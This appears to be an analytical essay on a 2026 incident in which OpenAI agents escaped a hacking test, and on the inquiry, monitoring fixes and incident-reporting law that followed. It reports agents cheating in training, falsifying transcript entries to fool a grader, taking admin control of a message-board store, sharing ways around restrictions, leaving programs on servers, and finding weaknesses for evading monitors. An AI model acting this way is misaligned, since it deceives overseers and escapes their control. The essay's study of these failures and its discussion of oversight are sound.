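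The evidence about the causes in training comes from OpenAI alone. Its review found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had become more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. In some cases, training had rewarded the model for completing a task by cheating, which encouraged it to cheat again. This explanation is plausible, and it is more credible because it is unflattering to OpenAI, but no outsider has published a check of it.

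### Analysts that needed watching

Nobody could have read all the evidence. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need about 65 working years to read them all.

The investigators therefore relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, classify messages and select passages for people to read. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, but the investigators say the agents were often unreliable. Some errors went unnoticed for quite a while. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them.

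These analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Readers on the forum LessWrong pointed to an example in a footnote. An agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the first analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it.

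The investigators found no sign that the analysts had lied, but couldn't rule it out. A model that had cooperated with other agents against its instructions might also protect them in its analysis. Having another company's model analyse part of the evidence would have been a useful check, as would planting a few invented transcripts with known misbehaviour. Wijk and colleagues don't say whether OpenAI would have allowed another company's model.

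### A record that the agents could alter

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the automated grader. The investigators discovered this only on their third visit, after an earlier AI search for deception had missed it.

OpenAI's own report gives a different impression, as the company writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The statements may be compatible if OpenAI meant that no agent changed a log after the system had stored it, since an entry can also be false when it is first written. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't address the difference.

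A tamper-evident log wouldn't expose an entry that was false from the start. Investigators also need an independent record of the events, made by a system that the agent can't reach, such as a network monitor outside the test environment. They can then look for actions that appear in only one of the two records.

Comparing the transcripts with the message board helped, but the board wasn't independent either. On 13 July, a week before OpenAI copied the board, agents gained administrator control of the store that held it. The investigators saw agents try to change or delete messages but never saw one succeed, so they think the copy is probably sound. In a 6 October post, METR argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as critical security infrastructure.

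### Access on the company's terms

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report except the inquiry's general scope and terms. The private version had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators kept the right to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and wrote that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to their conclusions.

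The investigators couldn't run the research model that had driven most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked all access to it, even for its own researchers. This was sensible containment, but it prevented the most useful experiments. The investigators could otherwise have given the model solvable tasks, or removed the message board, and measured how its behaviour changed.

Critics on LessWrong thought the team was much too small and the scope too narrow. One argued that the report "cannot be called an independent report in any sense" because OpenAI had so much control over it and METR's future access depends on the company's goodwill. The same critic praised the investigators' work and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Another reader responded to the general criticism by saying that a limited outside report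 was still far better than having only the company's own.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR needs good working relationships with companies and doesn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They admit that this pressure influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Their position is defensible, because OpenAI could have refused them access. The inquiry also produced findings that OpenAI had little reason to emphasise, including the falsified entries. Pressure of this kind is more likely to make investigators omit or soften findings than publish false ones, so readers can rely more on the report's statements than on its omissions. The terms would also have been better if the two sides had settled them before the incident, when METR could have declined without losing its chance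 to see the evidence.

In another review, from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The terms were worse than the earlier review's in one respect, because the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

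### The October dismissals

At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but got no details and nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies doing.

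OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

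The Wall Street Journal's sources, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Both accounts therefore connect the dismissals with such organisations, but they disagree about whether the researchers did anything wrong and whether the alleged offence was the real reason for the dismissals. Neither side has published the communications. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't release without exposing the same secrets, but outsiders can't tell.

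The dismissals could make the next inquiry harder even if they were justified. Wijk and colleagues relied on about nine OpenAI researchers to explain how the company had assembled the data, and they learned what was missing partly through those conversations. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three wrote in the letter that communications about their firing had discouraged open disagreement. Employees who don't know what they may share will probably answer only what they are asked. Companies could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before an inquiry begins, what staff may share, and by keeping a record of what staff hand over. The record would protect the company against leaks and its employees against vague accusations.

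### Searching the old logs

The incident prompted AI companies to look for similar cases in their past logs. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents of its own and planned to have METR review them. OpenAI began reviewing "petabytes" of agent logs. On 26 September Axios reported on tens of thousands of cases, many of them from deliberate tests.

A number that large is hard to interpret. Companies deliberately provoke misbehaviour in some tests, and counting those cases with real escapes exaggerates the problem. Discarding every case labelled as a test would also be a mistake, because ExploitGym was a deliberate test too. It would be better to sort the cases by what the agent reached, starting with any in which it reached someone else's system.

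A large company could afford to study thousands of cases closely. The METR and Redwood inquiry used roughly $300 of computing per transcript, so examining 20,000 transcripts as thoroughly would cost about $6 million. Checking the results would be harder, because people would have to review far more work from the same unreliable AI analysts.

These searches also depend on what the models wrote down. OpenAI found the rise in cheating partly by searching the agents' written reasoning in millions of transcripts from past training and test runs. The agents in this incident often wrote out their intentions very plainly. A model that cheats without writing about it would be much harder to find this way.

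More cases have since become public. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page lists a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, published with six initial reports, and an account of unauthorised activity by its models that affected Australian government websites. The Insider, a Russian news site, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had turned a German-language wiki into a place to share ways around restrictions, similar to the message board in the package store.

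METR also runs agents in tests, so it checked its own records too. In an initial scan, METR (2026) found no evidence that any of these agents had hacked a third party.

### Alerts are faster than decisions

In another incident in September, an OpenAI agent in training got past the internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. They ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

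Detection was much faster than in July, when agents were on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI noticed a problem. But OpenAI took five times as long to stop the run as the 30-minute limit it had set in August. It had published that rule no more than about a month earlier, and staff apparently didn't know how to apply it. OpenAI then paused some training and testing of its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

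On 9 November the company announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Each job has an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing any output for that job. After a stop order, the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that if Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests, so an agent gains nothing by disabling it.

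OpenAI put the switch there because all the experiments have to go through the same few systems to use a model. Many researchers write the code for their own experiments and change it often, so a stop function in that code could easily fail. In serious cases, the monitor can also send the stop order itself, which matters more than the 35 seconds because people's uncertainty seems to have contributed to the delay in September. For less serious alerts, someone still has to decide whether to send the order.

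OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes broader changes. The company now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the new environment or contact agents they should be isolated from. Researchers also need an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough, before they run agents.

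Control Room cuts off the model's output, but programs that the agent has already launched may keep running. In July, agents left programs on Hugging Face's servers and in OpenAI's own systems. Responders still have to find and remove those programs, and on another company's servers they need that company's help.

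## Legal duties to report incidents and to keep or delete logs

Until recently, AI companies could mostly decide whom to tell about a safety failure. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 now require them to report some incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. All three laws set thresholds too high to cover most of the failures in the earlier cases. Privacy law requires companies to delete many of the logs that investigators need, but a lawsuit can force them to keep logs they had promised to delete.

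### The three reporting laws

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't set a number of days, but a Code of Practice does (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the deadlines. Meta has the same duty to report, but it didn't sign the Code and so hasn't accepted its deadlines.

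The table also draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that an amendment signed on 27 March aligned some of New York's key definitions with California's but kept a much shorter deadline.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
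|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duty since August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Reportable incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to model weights; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; some deception by a model | Same as California |
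| Clock starts | When the company learns that its model was involved | When it discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
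| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for 24-hour reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports |
| Contents | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, model and response; root cause later | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Same as California |
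| Keeping records | Incident documentation for at least five years | No rule for incident records | No rule for incident records |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A developer could meet the states' requirements with a single paragraph, but the Code requires something much closer to a full investigation. The company must send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include a root cause analysis, with the inputs that produced the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. The Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose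 AI models*.

No reporting period starts until the company knows something about the incident, so poor monitoring also delays the deadline. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July 2026, but OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its agents until 20 July. Counted from then, the Code's five-day limit would have expired on 25 July, two weeks after the attack began. Under New York's wording, a company can't gain time by putting off a formal decision about what happened.

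The state penalties are small and apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller developers of frontier models also have to report. The EU maximum, by contrast, would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. However, in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

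Later legal changes do not seem to have altered these duties. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the main changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) concern other matters, such as later deadlines for high-risk AI systems. In the United States, a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress does not appear to have overridden either state law. If an equivalent federal reporting standard is created, both states can let developers follow it instead.

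### Applying the definitions to three events

| Event | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A working jailbreak that nobody has used | No report, but possibly a "near miss" | No report |
| A jailbreak used in a real intrusion | Probably, if the breach is serious | Only if the damage is enormous, and perhaps not even then |
| A model that breaks out of a test environment | Depends on the harm and on which model it was | Unclear unless someone is hurt |

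If a jailbreak has not been used, nobody has suffered harm, so there is no serious incident to report in the EU. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might fit that description. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that signatories have to consider near misses when they identify risks and when they decide whether to revise their safety frameworks. They don't have to report a near miss by itself.

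In the two states, an incident requires actual harm or deception by the model itself, so a user's jailbreak alone does not qualify. None of the three laws would therefore have required a report of Amazon's Fable 5 finding, which led the US government to restrict the model worldwide.

The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that their model led to, directly or indirectly, which could include an intrusion carried out with a jailbroken model. However, the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority. A company could argue that it only has to report an intrusion that also causes one of the harms the Act lists. The theft of personal data might qualify, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but it is harder to argue that the theft of source code does.

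Under the state laws, the intrusion would have to involve a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count, so an attack that causes $600 million in damage and wipes $2 billion off the victim's market value wouldn't meet the $1 billion threshold. If attackers cause $50 million in damage at each of 30 companies, the total is $1.5 billion, but it is unclear from the text whether that is one incident or 30.

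A cyberattack also counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Anthropic estimated that people stepped in for four to six important decisions per attack in the 2025 espionage campaign. If that is meaningful supervision, the campaign would fall outside this part of the definition however much damage it did. A prosecutor could try another part, which covers a model "evading the control" of its developer, but it is doubtful whether obeying a jailbreaker counts as evasion.

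The states also exclude risks from information already public in similar form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic's severity scale, by contrast, counts other AI models as existing tools. A jailbreak that only produces information that a rival's chatbot also provides could therefore score zero on that scale without qualifying for the legal exclusion.

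**Breakout from a test**
Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic both told them about their July incidents before going public, according to a Reuters report relayed by Financial Express in *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

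The Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before its release. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, which weakens any argument that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though it is unclear whether a test that reaches the real world by accident counts.

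OpenAI has since reported an event even further from the definition of a serious incident, in which its agents had taken over a disused German wiki. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received a serious incident report. Hennis, who writes for a compliance-training firm, doubts that the Act required one, since nobody had died and no infrastructure had failed. He suggests that reading the law narrowly would have made OpenAI look bad, because it had just promised to disclose more. The Commission didn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

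In California, loss of control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face incident could still qualify under the deception category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happen outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents falsified some transcript entries, apparently to find ways to fool an automated grader. The test measured hacking, so the exception for deception tests probably wouldn't apply. But OpenAI could argue that a grader isn't a control or a monitor, or that small falsifications don't make a catastrophe more likely.

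Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported the incident to California, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where members of the public can also report incidents confidentially. Cal OES must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York's office must do so from 2028.

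### Voluntary arrangements with the US government

Officials are most likely to hear about an unused jailbreak if a company has promised to tell them. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify the appropriate officials. It also promised to share the new safeguards it builds in response with the government for testing, and to send officials its reports on malicious users before publishing them.

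Anthropic will also take part in a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities that several US agencies run together. President Trump created the clearinghouse in section 2(d) of his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It should be useful when an AI model finds a flaw in widely used software, since one company can't contact everyone who runs that software.

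A jailbreak is a different kind of weakness because it lies in the AI model's safeguards, which only the developer can fix. Anthropic lists its promise to report jailbreaks and its participation in the clearinghouse as separate items, so it may not intend to send jailbreaks there.

The promise covers cases that the three laws miss, but it is much vaguer because Anthropic sets no deadline and doesn't define "significant". The company could fix both problems by promising, for example, to report within three days any jailbreak rated high or critical on its severity scale. The promise is voluntary, but Anthropic published it on the day the government lifted the export controls, and officials could threaten new controls if the company broke it.

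### What the GDPR allows companies to keep

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to conversation logs that can be linked to a person. Its data minimisation rule allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and its storage limitation rule prohibits keeping that data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so each company has to justify its own. Preventing abuse is a legitimate purpose, but a company may not keep old chats just because they might be useful one day.

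Users can also ask a company to erase their data. The company can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, or to meet a duty under EU law or the national law of an EU member state. A duty under California law wouldn't be enough. Because of these exceptions, an attacker can't necessarily erase the evidence by filing a request.

The Code's five-year rule covers only the documentation of incidents, which limits its conflict with the GDPR. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million conversations a day, keeping every conversation for five years would mean storing about 180 billion. Keeping only the 1,081 a day that reach a reviewer would mean storing about two million, and few of those would involve a reportable incident.

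Evidence is harder to preserve when nobody has recognised it yet. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission wants providers to record relevant information continuously, because early signs of an incident are often lost or overwritten before the provider learns of it. Deleting unflagged chats after 30 days can also erase these signs. The Code allows such gaps as long as the company notes in its report what is missing.

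A company that wants to keep chats for 90 days should therefore collect evidence that it needs to. It could count how many past investigations depended on chats more than 30 days old, and record what harm those chats helped it stop. It could also delete names and account details early and keep only what it needs to recognise an attack pattern.

Under the GDPR, a company must also notify a data protection authority if an outsider or an unauthorised employee gets into its stored chats, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It normally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to do so. The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still going through the legislative process in July, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

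### The New York Times order

A lawsuit can override a company's deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, because they might show ChatGPT reproducing the newspaper's articles. OpenAI normally removed chats within 30 days after a user deleted them, but the order required it to keep them indefinitely, even though the users had no part in the dispute.

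The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The company stored the chats separately and said only a small legal and security team could open them, and only to meet its legal obligations, so the chats were of little use for investigating jailbreaks.

The general duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, along with new ones from accounts that the newspaper had identified. Wang then ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

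The case gave privacy-conscious businesses another reason to want zero data retention, since a court can't order a company to hand over chats it never stored. It also weakens the assurance that companies will use retained chats only for safety, because a company can't control what a judge will order in an unrelated lawsuit.

### Fear of lawsuits

A company's stored evidence can also hurt it in court, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this risk leads some developers to ignore jailbreak reports. They cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, as evidence that developers worry about liability. Anthropic lobbied against the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI later withdrew its support after a public backlash.

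This shows that OpenAI, like any large company, cares about liability, but it doesn't show that OpenAI avoids documenting failures. Its report on the Hugging Face incident was long and often unflattering. However, Hugging Face might have traced the break-in to OpenAI anyway, so staying silent would have been risky. Fear of lawsuits probably matters more for failures that outsiders don't know about.

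The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits show why a company might worry that its safety reviews will be used against it in court. The plaintiffs rely heavily on the fact that OpenAI's staff reviewed the shooter's account and discussed calling the police. Without that review, it would be harder to prove what the company knew. But good records can also help a defendant. If OpenAI's reviewers wrote down sensible reasons for their decision, those notes may be the company's best evidence that it took reasonable care.

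Writing down what went wrong will usually be worth the legal risk for the company as a whole. Suppose a written root cause analysis would add $20 million to the damages if someone sued, and the chance of a lawsuit is 1%. The expected cost is $200,000. If the analysis reduces the chance of another failure costing $50 million from 3% to 1%, it saves $1 million on average. The manager who decides whether to write it may see things differently, because they could be blamed for a damaging document but are unlikely to get credit for preventing a failure.

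Current laws give developers limited protection when they report incidents. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests, but that doesn't stop a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy. New York's law also states that it gives private citizens no new right to sue. In the EU, signatories of the Code recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", as Hennis notes, but a plaintiff could still use the facts in the report.

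Companies can also have lawyers direct an investigation, which may keep some of its documents out of court. Plaintiffs can still obtain the underlying facts, and the secrecy makes it harder to share lessons with engineers or other developers.

Air accident investigation is a better model. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can still use the underlying facts. Legislators could also keep an AI company's root cause analysis out of such lawsuits if the company reported the incident on time and preserved the logs. Victims would keep their evidence, and engineers could write frankly about what went wrong. Legislators should not protect the company from liability for the harm, since that would weaken its reason to prevent the next failure.

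Employees also need protection when a company fails to report. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents for disclosing information that they reasonably believe shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law by the company. But it protects disclosures only to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. If the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October shared information with an outside safety organisation, this part of the law wouldn't protect them. The AI Office's new whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports, but those also go to a regulator. Legislators could extend protection to disclosures made to approved outside evaluators, who may understand a technical warning sooner than a prosecutor would.
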